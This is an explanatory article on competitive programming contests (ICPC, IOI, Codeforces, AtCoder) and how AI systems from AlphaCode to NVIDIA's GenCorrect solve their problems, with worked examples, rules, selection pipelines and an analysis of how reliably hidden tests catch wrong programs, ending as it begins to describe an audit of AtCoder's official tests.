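# Programming contests and ratings as evidence of superhuman coding

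## What does a programming contest test?

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve set problems in a limited time. Each problem describes an input and the output a program must produce from it, and judging software checks every submission. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, grew out of a competition held in 1970. The 38th International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary-school students, took place in Tashkent in August 2026. The websites Codeforces and AtCoder run online contests year-round.

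AI developers have tested their systems on these contests since 2022, when DeepMind presented AlphaCode, a contest-solving system built on a language model. Two results from the summer of 2026 brought the word "superhuman" into use. In July an OpenAI system finished ahead of all the human finalists in both divisions of AtCoder's world final, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In August a team at the chip maker NVIDIA ran its own system on the IOI problems during the contest, and *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored higher than the best contestant. How much such results mean depends on what the problems require, who takes part and under which rules.

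### A small problem, worked through

A contest might ask for a program that takes a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers and a target, and counts the pairs in the list that add up to the target. For the list 1, 2, 4, 5 and the target 6, the answer is 2, because 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6. The program must also stay within time and memory limits. *A-ProS* (2026), which tests AI systems on contest problems, gives typical limits of 1 to 2 seconds and 256 megabytes.

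The obvious program, which checks every pair, is correct but too slow to pass. A list of 200,000 numbers contains about 20 billion pairs (200,000 × 199,999 / 2), so a computer that checks a billion pairs a second needs about twenty seconds.

A faster program goes through the list once and keeps a table of the numbers it has already passed. At each number, it looks up how many earlier numbers would combine with it to make the target, adds that many to the total, and then enters the number in the table. The 200,000 lookups and 200,000 entries take a small fraction of a second.

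Faster programs can introduce new mistakes. A contestant might first count how often each number occurs, then add up the partners of every number and halve the result, because this counts each pair twice. The method works until a number is exactly half the target. With the list 1, 3, 3, 5 and a target of 6, the program counts each 3 as its own partner and prints 3, when the answer is 2. Another contestant might write the one-pass program correctly but store the total in a 32-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 2,147,483,647. The table shows how four programs would fare on four tests.

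| Test | Right answer | Every pair | Count, then halve | One pass, 32-bit total | One pass, 64-bit total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5; target 6 | 2 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 1, 3, 3, 5; target 6 | 2 | correct | wrong (3) | correct | correct |
| 1 to 200,000; target 200,001 | 100,000 | too slow | correct | correct | correct |
| 200,000 copies of 3; target 6 | 19,999,900,000 | too slow | wrong (20,000,000,000) | wrong (typically −1,474,936,480) | correct |

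Contestants would normally see only a test like the one in the top row. The others are hidden tests, which the judge uses to decide whether a program is correct and fast enough. In the formal description given in *RefineRL* (2026), the judge runs the program on each hidden input, compares the output with the expected one, and counts the problem as solved only if every output matches.

The problem's setter has to think of those inputs beforehand. *AutoCode* (2025), a study of whether language models can write contest problems, lists the setter's duties as fixing the limits on the input, choosing how to distribute the test data, and including the edge cases that rule out shortcuts. If the setter of the pair problem had forgotten the repeated 3s, the halving program would have passed.

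Pair counting is a beginner's exercise. In a hard problem, the slow program is often just as easy to write, but the contestant may spend hours looking for the idea that makes it fast. A contest therefore mainly tests the ability to find an efficient method for a precisely stated task and turn it into a short program without error.

### The rules of the four settings

At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three students from the same university share one computer for five hours and face ten or more problems (twelve in 2025). A submission earns full credit or none. The judges tell the team only whether they accepted it and, if not, whether the reason was a compilation error, a run-time error, an exceeded time limit or a wrong answer. Teams are ranked by the number of problems solved, then by lowest total time. Each solved problem adds the time from the start of the contest to the accepted submission,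 plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected submission except compilation errors. For example, a team that solves a problem at minute 100 after two wrong answers adds 140 minutes to its total. Rejected submissions on problems the team never solves add no time. Under the ICPC rules for 2026, the top four teams receive gold medals.

On each of two days, IOI contestants work alone for five hours on three problems. Each problem is worth 100 points, which the setters divide among subtasks with different restrictions on the input. If the IOI set the pair problem, it might give 30 points for solving it on lists of at most 2,000 numbers. The program that tries every pair would need only 1,999,000 checks at most and would earn those 30 points, whereas it would earn nothing at the ICPC.

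The 2026 IOI rules allow 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes. A submission's score on a subtask is normally its worst score on any test in that subtask, so failing one test can lose all the subtask's points. But the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask across all submissions. Someone whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second earns 0 and 40, finishes with 70. After each submission, the contestant learns the subtask scores and, for each subtask not fully solved, why the program failed one test, but never sees the test itself. Contestants may not use the internet. Time limits are generous, for example double what the expected solution needs, so the contest rewards a better method more than fine tuning. About a twelfth of contestants win gold.

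Codeforces holds rated rounds, in which each result changes the contestant's rating, a number inferred from results against other contestants. Rounds are frequent. Codeforces records show Round 1071 on 23 December 2025 and Round 1091 on 7 April 2026. The site's founder, posting as MikeMirzayanov, set out the default rules more than a decade ago, and organisers may vary them. Under these defaults, a round lasts two hours and has five problems. A problem loses 1/250 of its starting value every minute, and each earlier attempt deducts 50 points, down to a floor of 30% of the starting value. A contestant who solves a 500-point problem after an hour, on the second attempt, receives 500 − 120 − 50 = 330 points.

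During the round, the judge runs programs on only a small set of pretests, and it runs the full set afterwards. Contestants who lock a solved problem, giving up the right to resubmit it, can read the solutions of others in the same room and propose an input to make one of those solutions fail. A successful "hack" earns 100 points, and an unsuccessful one loses 50.

**AtCoder**, a Japanese site, runs two kinds of contest. Its algorithm contests have problems with exact answers, like the three settings above. In its heuristic contests, contestants aim for a better solution to a problem whose optimum is hard to find, according to AtCoder's page for its third Masters Championship. A typical problem would be planning short delivery routes through a thousand addresses, where any valid plan earns a score and a shorter one earns a better score, but nobody knows the shortest.

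Each year AtCoder invites twelve people to the final of each division. For the 2026 finals, contestants earned points in qualifying contests during 2025, and the twelve with the highest totals in each division qualified. First place earned 100 points, second place 75 and thirtieth place 1, with half weight for short heuristic contests, according to AtCoder's *Announcement of AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026*. The leading qualifier in AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* was a Belarusian who competes as "tourist", with a rating of 3797.

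AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* gave contestants 420 minutes to solve five problems worth between 900 and 2,500 points. It ranked them by points and broke ties by time, adding five minutes for each incorrect attempt. The parallel contest for the public, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, is also listed at 420 minutes.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* set a single problem and spread the work over two days, whereas *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* gave contestants ten hours. Contestants in the 2026 final could resubmit every five minutes without penalty and watch a provisional ranking. The final ranking, however, came from running each contestant's last valid submission on new inputs, so tuning a program to the provisional inputs helped only if it also did well on the new ones.

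### Why evaluators like contest problems

A contest problem may take an expert hours to solve, yet a computer can check the answer in seconds. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls such problems "objectively gradable" and therefore an ideal testbed. Comparing a model's code with a reference solution works badly because very different texts can be equivalent programs, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) pointed out. One contestant could solve the pair problem with a table and another by sorting the list, and a judge that runs the code would accept both.

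Contests also supply new problems. According to the IOI's *call for tasks* for 2026, about ten proposals would be shortlisted, and the committee expected to use six. New problems help to avoid contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that models score higher on old Codeforces and LeetCode problems because they have memorised them. It also says that its own problems predate the training cutoffs of the models it tests, so its scores mix recall with reasoning. Ficek's team avoided this by running its system before the IOI had published the problems. A new problem can still call for a familiar method. Under the IOI's *ISC procedures and policies*, novelty counts in a proposal's favour, but a proposal that scores low on it can still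 be accepted.

Programming contests give evaluators free human results to compare with a model's. Few other tests of AI systems have so many people who made a serious effort on the same tasks. One Codeforces round in January 2026 drew at least 24,054 entrants, and 35,480 teams took part in the 2026 ICPC season. An evaluator can run a model on a past contest and rank it among the human entrants. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) did this for seven university contests by adding each model to the official scoreboard as another team and finding its percentile from the number of problems it solved, ignoring time penalties.

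Evaluators also report a measure that has no human counterpart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced the usual way to estimate it: draw n samples for a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. Take a problem on which 10 of 200 samples are correct. Pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 41% and pass@100 about 99.9%, for the same model and the same problem.

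A high pass@100 means only that at least one of a hundred programs is very probably correct. An IOI contestant may submit only fifty per task, and an ICPC team is penalized for each wrong submission, so a system competing under their rules must also pick out a correct program. Comparisons can also favor the human contestants. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared single, unrevised answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the scores of IOI contestants, who had five hours and could submit up to fifty times per task. The paper warns that this is not a head-to-head comparison.

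### What "superhuman" can mean

Percentiles support the weakest claim, that a system does better than most contestants. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* estimated a Codeforces rating of 2724 for an early version of o3, which put it at the 99.8th percentile. In a field of 10,000, about twenty people would still rank above it.

A stronger claim is that a system does better than the best human within the contest's limits. The NVIDIA result is an example. Its system scored 535.4 points out of 600, against 498.27 for the top contestant, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access. The team ran the test itself, without IOI supervision. The system used up to 760 graphics processors at once, and Ficek and colleagues warn against reading the result as a comparison at equal resources. The top contestant was also only the best of that year's school students.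 AtCoder's finals are a harder test of this claim because their twelve finalists come from a year of contests open to adults. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's system solved all five algorithm problems there, including two that no finalist solved.

The strongest claim of superhuman coding is that a system outperforms the best humans even when they have unlimited time. An algorithm contest can hardly show this, because every problem comes with a reference solution written by its setter. Before an ICPC final, the judges also solve every problem in at least two groups of programming languages. A system with a perfect score has therefore matched what people had already done without the contest's time limit, even on problems that no contestant solved.

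A heuristic contest has no such ceiling, because a better answer may always exist. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's system in the 2025 heuristic final, guessed after the 2026 final that people would have to work on the problem for several extra days or longer to reach the system's score, but he warned that any such estimate was uncertain. His guess implies that the system had a large lead within the two-day contest but that people could catch up with more time. To test that, AtCoder would have to let the finalists keep working on the same problem for as long as they wished.

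## How do AI systems solve contest problems?

A language model writes a program one token, or short piece of text, at a time, choosing each token partly at random. Given the same problem a thousand times, it writes many different programs, and on a hard problem almost all of them are wrong. A contest system built on such a model therefore has to generate candidate programs and then choose a few to submit.

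Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs for a problem, 20 of them are correct, and the system may submit ten. Ten programs picked at random will include a correct one about 2% of the time. If a quick check discards 9,900 wrong programs and keeps the 20 correct ones, ten random picks from the remaining 100 will include a correct one about 90% of the time. The check improves the system's results without improving the model, because a correct program earns points only if the system submits it.

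Good checks are hard to build because the system doesn't have the correct outputs to test against. It can generate any number of test inputs, but to be sure of the expected outputs it needs a correct program, which is what it is trying to find. Much of the engineering since 2022 has gone into getting around this problem.

### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's first contest system. DeepMind trained models on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on about 13,000 contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs. To vary the programs, the engineers asked for half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic labels and difficulty ratings into the prompt.

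AlphaCode then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, the only tests for which it had the correct answers, and discarded the programs that failed. This removed about 99% of them. On roughly a tenth of the problems no program passed, while on others thousands did.

Many of the remaining programs implemented the same solution with different code, so submitting several of them would have wasted attempts. To avoid this, a separate model generated new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped programs that printed the same outputs on them. This step, called clustering, doesn't require knowing the correct outputs because it only compares programs with each other. Even an invalid input can help distinguish two programs.

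AlphaCode submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to ten in all. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because programs can be wrong in many ways while correct ones tend to behave alike. In the example above, the 20 correct programs would form one cluster. If the 80 wrong ones failed in a variety of ways, that cluster would probably be the largest, and AlphaCode would submit a program from it first.

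When the ten submissions were picked at random without filtering, the share of problems solved stayed flat however many programs the model wrote. With a million programs per problem, filtering let the largest model solve 31.8% of the problems in a validation set, and clustering raised this to 34.2%. Perfect selection of which programs to submit would have raised it considerably further. Writing more programs brought diminishing returns. The full system solved 21.0% with a thousand programs per problem, so a thousandfold increase added about 13 percentage points.

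Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes much the same procedure with a stronger model, Gemini Pro. The engineers trained several versions to get more varied programs and dropped Python because the C++ programs were better. Filtering left an average of about 50,000 programs per problem. The system kept the ten largest clusters, and a second Gemini Pro model, trained to estimate whether a program is correct, chose one program to submit from each cluster.

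AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for its predecessor, AlphaCode. It needed about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million, although this improvement reflects all the changes between the two systems, including those to the scorer. Google DeepMind considered AlphaCode 2 too costly to run at scale and too dependent on filtering out obviously bad programs.

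In both systems, people designed the whole procedure, including how to vary the prompts, when to filter programs and in what order to submit them. The models generated the programs, the test inputs and, in AlphaCode 2, the scores.

### o1-ioi: more training and a longer pipeline

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the kinds of attempt that succeed become more likely. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and can run code along the way, so a single sample may include several drafts that it tested and repaired.

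For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI continued this training on difficult programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also sets out the elaborate selection procedure that its engineers built around the model:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate prompt for each one, with the text about the other subtasks removed. The model wrote 10,000 programs per subtask.
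2. The model wrote further programs that generated random test inputs, and others, called validators, that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, until it had 256.
3. It clustered the candidates by their outputs on those inputs.
4. It scored each candidate using a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and any failures on the public examples. A cluster's score was the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. After a failed attempt, the system therefore tended to try a different cluster.
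5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

The engineers tuned the weights of the scores and penalties by simulating submissions on problems from earlier olympiads.

The system also had a rule for using solved subtasks to check candidates for harder, more general ones. A program that solved an easier subtask gave correct outputs for all inputs that met that subtask's restrictions, so the system could discard any candidate that disagreed with it on those inputs. In the pair problem, a program accepted for lists of up to 2,000 numbers would supply the expected answers for all such lists, and a candidate for longer lists would have to match them.

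The selection procedure earned o1-ioi 213 points at the olympiad, while 50 random submissions per problem would have averaged 156. With up to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362. Selection therefore helped a good deal, but it still earned only about 59% of the points the system scored with the higher limit.

### o3 and the brute-force check

OpenAI dropped most of these steps for o3. The model received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs for it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. These submissions scored above the gold threshold on the 2024 problems.

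OpenAI attributes the improvement to strategies that o3 learned during reinforcement learning. For example, when a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a simple but slow brute-force program and compares its outputs with those of the faster solution. Human contestants use this check too. It works on small inputs, where even the slow program can finish in time to supply the correct answers.

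In the pair problem, for example, suppose the model's fast program is the faulty one that adds up every number's partners and halves the total, rounding down. The model also writes the program that tries every pair. It then generates random lists of four numbers between 1 and 5, sets the target to 6 and runs both programs on each list.

| Random list | Every pair | Count, then halve | Same answer? |
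|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 1, 4 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 4 | no |

In the second list, the fast program wrongly treats the 3 as its own partner, which makes the total 5 instead of 4. The program halves this and rounds down to 2, which is still the correct answer. In the third list, each of the three 3s counts three partners, including itself. The total is 9, so the program prints 4, but there are only three pairs. The model can now trace the mistake by hand on a list of four numbers.

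The mistake shows only when a list contains at least two 3s, which happens in about 18% of such lists, so twenty random lists would reveal it about 98% of the time. This works only because the range of values is narrow. With four numbers between 1 and 999 and a target of 1,000, only about six lists in a million would contain 500 twice, and the faulty program would almost certainly pass.

The check can miss other errors too. Four numbers form at most six pairs, so these lists never produce a total too large for a 32-bit integer. They also can't show that a program is too slow on long lists. And if the model has misread the problem, both of its programs may contain the same mistake and give matching answers on every input.

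OpenAI's published example of o3 doing this is just as small. The model ran its fast and slow programs on ten random strings of one to four letters, each letter an *a* or a *b*, and found no mismatch.

Other researchers have tried to find revealing inputs more systematically. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, built an agent that studies the candidate programs and searches for inputs on which they behave differently. In their tests, the agent improved the choice of programs by up to 10 to 15 percentage points over strong methods that also run the candidates. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model to judge a single program from the problem statement and source code, and to give an input on which the program fails if it judges the program wrong. Training raised the share of wrong programs for which the model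 found such an input from 40.61% to 62.67%.

OpenAI has published much less about its later contest systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the company used an ensemble of general reasoning models for the 2025 ICPC finals. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the 2026 AtCoder system as a model with a small harness (surrounding software) that increases the computation spent on a problem. His description suggests that OpenAI still uses o3's simpler approach, but outsiders can't tell how the harness chooses what to submit.

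### GenCluster: choosing among thousands of programs

NVIDIA's researchers have described their methods in more detail. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of choosing from the same pool of programs. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, to write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI. Their system, GenCluster, generates test inputs and groups the programs into clusters, much as o1-ioi did, and then ranks the clusters in a tournament.

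The system selects the program with the longest reasoning behind it from each cluster. In each of ten matches, a language model reads the problem, the selected program and a program from another randomly chosen cluster, and picks the better program. The system ranks the clusters by wins and submits programs from the highest-ranked ones, up to the limit of 50 per problem.

GenCluster scored 446.75 points with the tournament, enough for gold. Random selection from the same pool scored 300.10, and ranking clusters by size, as AlphaCode did, scored 299.87. Ranking by size helps when correct programs are common enough to form a large cluster. On problems this hard, a model may write three correct programs and thirty that share the same mistake, so ranking by size would favor the incorrect programs.

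Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored lowest, at 277.36. A similar rule had worked well for o3 on the 2024 problems, so that rule doesn't work for every model and contest. Reasoning length did help choose a program within a cluster, however. The score fell to 406.49 when the tournament used a random program from each cluster instead of the one with the longest reasoning.

The tournament takes a lot of compute and can miss the best program. Generating the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and judging them took about the same number. Samadi and colleagues warn that the judging model may respond to style or length instead of correctness. In 4 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was not in any of the 50 top-ranked clusters.

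### GenCorrect: learning from the judge

GenCluster stops working on a subtask once it has solved it, but unlike human contestants, it doesn't use the scores of failed submissions to write better programs. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a much smaller NVIDIA model use such feedback. The model had up to 50 rounds per subtask, and in each round it wrote 40 programs after seeing the earlier submissions and the judge's verdicts on them. It scored 439.28 on the 2025 IOI, about one point above the gold threshold.

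Ficek and colleagues developed the idea into GenCorrect, which runs five rounds on each IOI problem. A round has four steps.

1. **Generate.** The model writes up to 200 programs. The system discards those that don't compile or look unfinished.
2. **Select.** The system chooses ten programs that differ as much as possible. It starts with the one that ranks highest on simple signs such as completeness and length, and then repeatedly adds the program least like those already chosen:

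$$c_{\text{next}} \in \arg\max_{c \notin C}\ \min_{z \in C}\,[1-\text{sim}(c,z)]$$

Here *C* is the set chosen so far, and sim measures how much of their text two programs share. For example, a candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the two programs in *C* has a distance of 0.1 from the set. A candidate with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 has a distance of 0.5, so the system would add the second candidate. Once the system has chosen ten programs, it groups each remaining program with the most similar of the ten and submits the highest-ranked program from each group.

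3. **Submit.** The judge returns a score for every subtask.
4. **Feed back.** The system records the best score so far on each subtask. In the next round, the model sees these scores along with a few earlier programs and what each of them earned. The prompt tells it to pick one subtask with points still to gain, and allows it to ignore the old programs and start afresh.

GenCorrect's five rounds of ten submissions use all 50 that the IOI allows. It uses these submissions to get information about right answers from the judge. The model is also given the whole problem and chooses which subtask to attempt, whereas engineers made that choice for o1-ioi and GenCluster.

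### How much each stage contributes

Ficek and colleagues measured each stage on the 2025 IOI with a fairly small model, Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. They first applied supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate 1.2 million solutions, with reasoning, that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had written for contest problems. They then applied reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 for any other. The finished model is called Nemotron-3-Nano-CC.

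| Stage | Programs written per problem | Programs submitted per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 130 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 291 |
| GenCorrect, first round | up to 200 | 10 | 360.6 |
| GenCorrect, all five rounds | up to 1,000 | 50 | 468.2 |

Training the model to imitate a stronger one raised its score by 150 points, and reinforcement learning added only 11. During reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at a problem at a time and learned from the difference between the successful and unsuccessful ones. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gain was small partly because the model learned nothing when all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed. Thirty steps of reinforcement learning on the base model, without fine-tuning, raised the score only from 130 to about 149.

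The 177 points that GenCorrect added came partly from submitting more programs. About 70 came in the first round, when the model had no feedback and the system submitted ten programs instead of one. The other four rounds added nearly 108, but they also added 40 submissions, so that gain can't all be attributed to feedback.

The trained model would have scored 461 if it could have submitted all 200 of its programs and kept the best score on each subtask. The first round of GenCorrect also wrote 200 programs but could submit only ten, and it scored about 100 points less, which shows how many points are still lost in choosing what to submit. Extra attempts also couldn't make up for weak training, since the base model reached only 272 with all 200 programs counted, less than the trained model scored with a single program.

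Feedback seems to help less when the judge reveals less. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where a program is either accepted or rejected, Nano-CC's average rose from 8.6 to 9.4 problems solved out of 12 and began to level off after the third round.

For the live run at the 2026 IOI, the team used a much larger model and restored some hand-built components. In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, ran them on generated inputs as GenCluster does, and ranked them with a scoring script the model had written for that problem. The team also stored the model's numbers at lower precision and had it predict several tokens at a time, which together made it 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-program score on the 2025 problems by 6.6 percentage points.

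The adapted system scored 535.4 in the live contest. In five runs after the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.7, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The adapted system's score is well within that range, so a single run can't establish that the additions helped.

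## How reliably do hidden tests catch wrong programs?

A judge runs each program on a limited set of inputs, and a wrong program passes if none of those inputs exposes its mistake. This makes a contest score only as reliable as the tests. Some AI systems were scored on the contest's own tests, and others on tests that researchers reconstructed afterwards. The reconstructed tests usually let more wrong programs through.

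### Building a test suite

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which a slow program can pass random tests. The input is a tree, a set of numbered points (nodes) in which every node except the root has a link to one parent. Each link has a length, and the program must add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. Suppose the tree has up to 200,000 nodes, the lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and every parent has a lower number than its children.

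The simplest program climbs from each node to the root, adding up the link lengths on the way. A faster one goes through the nodes in numerical order and finds each node's distance from the root by taking its parent's distance, which it has already computed, and adding the length of the link between them.

A setter might generate test trees by picking each node's parent at random from the lower-numbered nodes. In such a tree with 200,000 nodes, a node is on average about 12 links from the root, so the climbing program needs about 2.4 million steps and finishes in a fraction of a second. In a chain, where each node's parent is the node before it, the same program needs about 20 billion steps and runs out of time.

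| Test | Climb from every node | One pass, 32-bit total | One pass, 64-bit total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 trees with five nodes | correct | correct | correct |
| Random tree, 200,000 nodes | correct | correct | correct |
| Chain, 200,000 nodes | too slow | wrong | correct |

The chain also exposes the program that stores its total in a 32-bit integer. The distances in the random tree add up to about 1.2 billion, which fits, but those in a chain with random lengths add up to about 10 trillion.

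A good suite combines several kinds of test. Small exhaustive tests, such as all 24 trees with five nodes, catch mistakes in the logic. Random tests can catch mistakes that the setter didn't foresee. Maximum-size tests catch slow programs and overflowing totals, though in this example the tree must also have the right shape. Setters therefore also write tests to defeat each wrong approach they expect contestants to try.

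On yes-or-no problems, a program that always prints "yes" may pass if the answer to nearly every random input is "yes". To prevent this, He et al. have a language model write separate input generators for each possible answer.

Setters also need a validator to reject inputs that break the problem's limits and, where several outputs are right, a checker to judge the program's output. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting tasks in an order that respects their dependencies. Ten tasks with no dependencies have 3,628,800 valid orders, so the judge can't compare the output with a single expected answer. Instead, the checker confirms that each task comes after those it depends on. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 30% of contest problems have no unique correct output.

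*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that before a contest, a coordinator and at least two expert testers typically look for weaknesses in the tests until no known wrong or slow program passes. Mistakes still happen, such as the incorrect test that Wang and colleagues mention in Problem J of the 2007 ICPC World Finals.

### Pretests and hacks on Codeforces

Suppose the pretests for the tree problem, which Codeforces runs during the round, contained only random trees. The climbing program would pass them, but another contestant in the same room could hack it by submitting a chain of 200,000 nodes. If the organisers then added the chain to the full tests, every other climbing program in the round would fail.

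Hacks can catch mistakes that the problem setter didn't foresee, because contestants are trying to break programs that people actually wrote. But hacks only catch mistakes that someone notices, and contestants have little time to look.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that in OpenAI's simulated Codeforces rounds, each model could make ten submissions per problem against the full tests, whereas human contestants see only pretest results during a round. A model could therefore try again after a failure that a person would have discovered too late. OpenAI argues that this matters little because pretests in the top division usually agree closely with the full tests. The paper's detailed results support this for o3, which solved 73 problems, 62 of them on the first submission, so the extra information could have helped it on at most 11 of the problems it solved.

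### Errors in reconstructed tests

Researchers who build a benchmark often can't obtain the official tests. For CodeContests, AlphaCode's dataset of contest problems, Li and colleagues collected the tests that Codeforces displayed after each contest. But the site cut off tests longer than about 400 characters, so the dataset lacked the large inputs that catch slow programs.

Li's team picked 50 problems that a smaller AlphaCode model had solved and checked one passing program for each by hand. Of the programs that passed the collected tests, about 12 per problem, 62% were wrong and another 26% were too slow.

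The team then generated more tests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct human-written programs all gave the same output on it. They also removed evaluation problems with too few tests. In a second check, with about 204 tests per problem, only 4% of the passing programs were wrong, but 42% were too slow.

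The drop in the false-positive rate from 62% to 4% therefore leaves out slow programs, which a contest would also reject. With slow programs included, the rate fell from 88% to 46%. The samples were small, and the 4% is two programs out of 50.

These errors affect the published result that AlphaCode solved 34.2% of validation problems. If the programs behind that figure were wrong or slow as often as those in the hand check, AlphaCode would have met the contest's requirements on only about 18% of the problems. This estimate is rough because the hand check used a smaller model and one program per problem. AlphaCode's Codeforces ranking doesn't have this weakness, since Li's team submitted those programs to the site's own judge.

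Reconstructed tests can also produce false negatives, in which a correct program fails. Suppose the input to the tree problem lists node 4 as the parent of node 5, and a random change turns that 4 into a 5. Node 5 is now its own parent, which the problem statement forbids. Programs that make one pass through the nodes would still print a number, and thirty of them might well agree on it. A correct program that works downward from the root would never reach node 5, so it would print a different total and fail the test.

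Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests met the limits in the problem statements. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports a similar 71.41% for a sample of 2,000 problems. Wang's team also ran 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of those problems, the CodeContests tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs, which the team attributes to invalid tests and missing checkers. A benchmark would underestimate a model's ability on such problems.

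To build CodeContests+, Wang's team had one AI agent write a program that generates test inputs and another write a validator that checks whether those inputs follow the problem's rules. When an input broke a rule, the first agent received an explanation and revised its generator. The new suite met the team's accuracy thresholds on over 80% more problems than CodeContests did, with about a quarter as many tests. The validator can still miss a rule, and the team had no automatic way to detect that.

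*CodeContests-O* (2026) repeatedly refines the tests using feedback from running programs on them. Its suite rejects 90.89% of wrong programs, compared with 81.52% for the original CodeContests. It accepts 89.37% of correct programs, so it wrongly rejects about one in ten.

### Why hard problems are the least reliable

Even a test suite that rejects 90% of wrong programs can give misleading results on a hard problem, where few programs are correct. If 500 of a model's 1,000 programs are correct, they pass along with 50 wrong ones, so about 9% of the passing programs are wrong. If only ten are correct, they pass along with 99 wrong ones, and about 91% of the passing programs are wrong.

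He et al. found this pattern when they compared reconstructed tests with official verdicts. Their own dataset, HardTests, covers about 26,600 problems and includes tests aimed at specific flawed approaches. The table gives the percentage of passing programs that were correct, for the easiest problems and for those at level 4 or above out of seven.

| Programs written by | CodeContests tests, easiest | CodeContests tests, level 4+ | HardTests, easiest | HardTests, level 4+ |
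|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model | 92.6% | 10.8% | 95.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 57.7% | 99.2% | 82.4% |
| Human contestants | 94.2% | 56.8% | 93.3% | 64.2% |

The human programs came from a different set of problems, so the human and model rows aren't directly comparable, but the drop from easy to hard problems appears in every row. HardTests accepted about 96% of GPT-4o's correct programs at level 4 or above and about 89% of the human ones.

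He and colleagues also found that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of the human ones. A test suite without large inputs would therefore pass a larger share of the models' wrong programs than of the human ones. These models are old and fairly weak. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs on most problems, so its passes are more reliable there, but they are less reliable on problems at the limit of its ability.

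Other benchmarks show the same weakness. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests increased. Ma and colleagues describe a program that passed all of a benchmark's tests but failed on an input their agent found.

Tests written by a model can still miss wrong programs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that such tests tend to catch mistakes typical of models but miss those typical of humans, such as integer overflow. *AetherCode* (2025) combined automatic generation with expert work, and its tests classified every program in its collection correctly. That is a demanding standard, but the tests might still miss a mistake that none of those programs contained.

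### Errors in official tests

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) found that AtCoder's official tests also let some wrong programs through. The audit covered 20,375 accepted human programs for 106 problems. An AI coding agent wrote up to 50 inputs per problem to try to make the programs fail. It saw the problem statement and one human solution, but neither the official tests nor the programs under audit.

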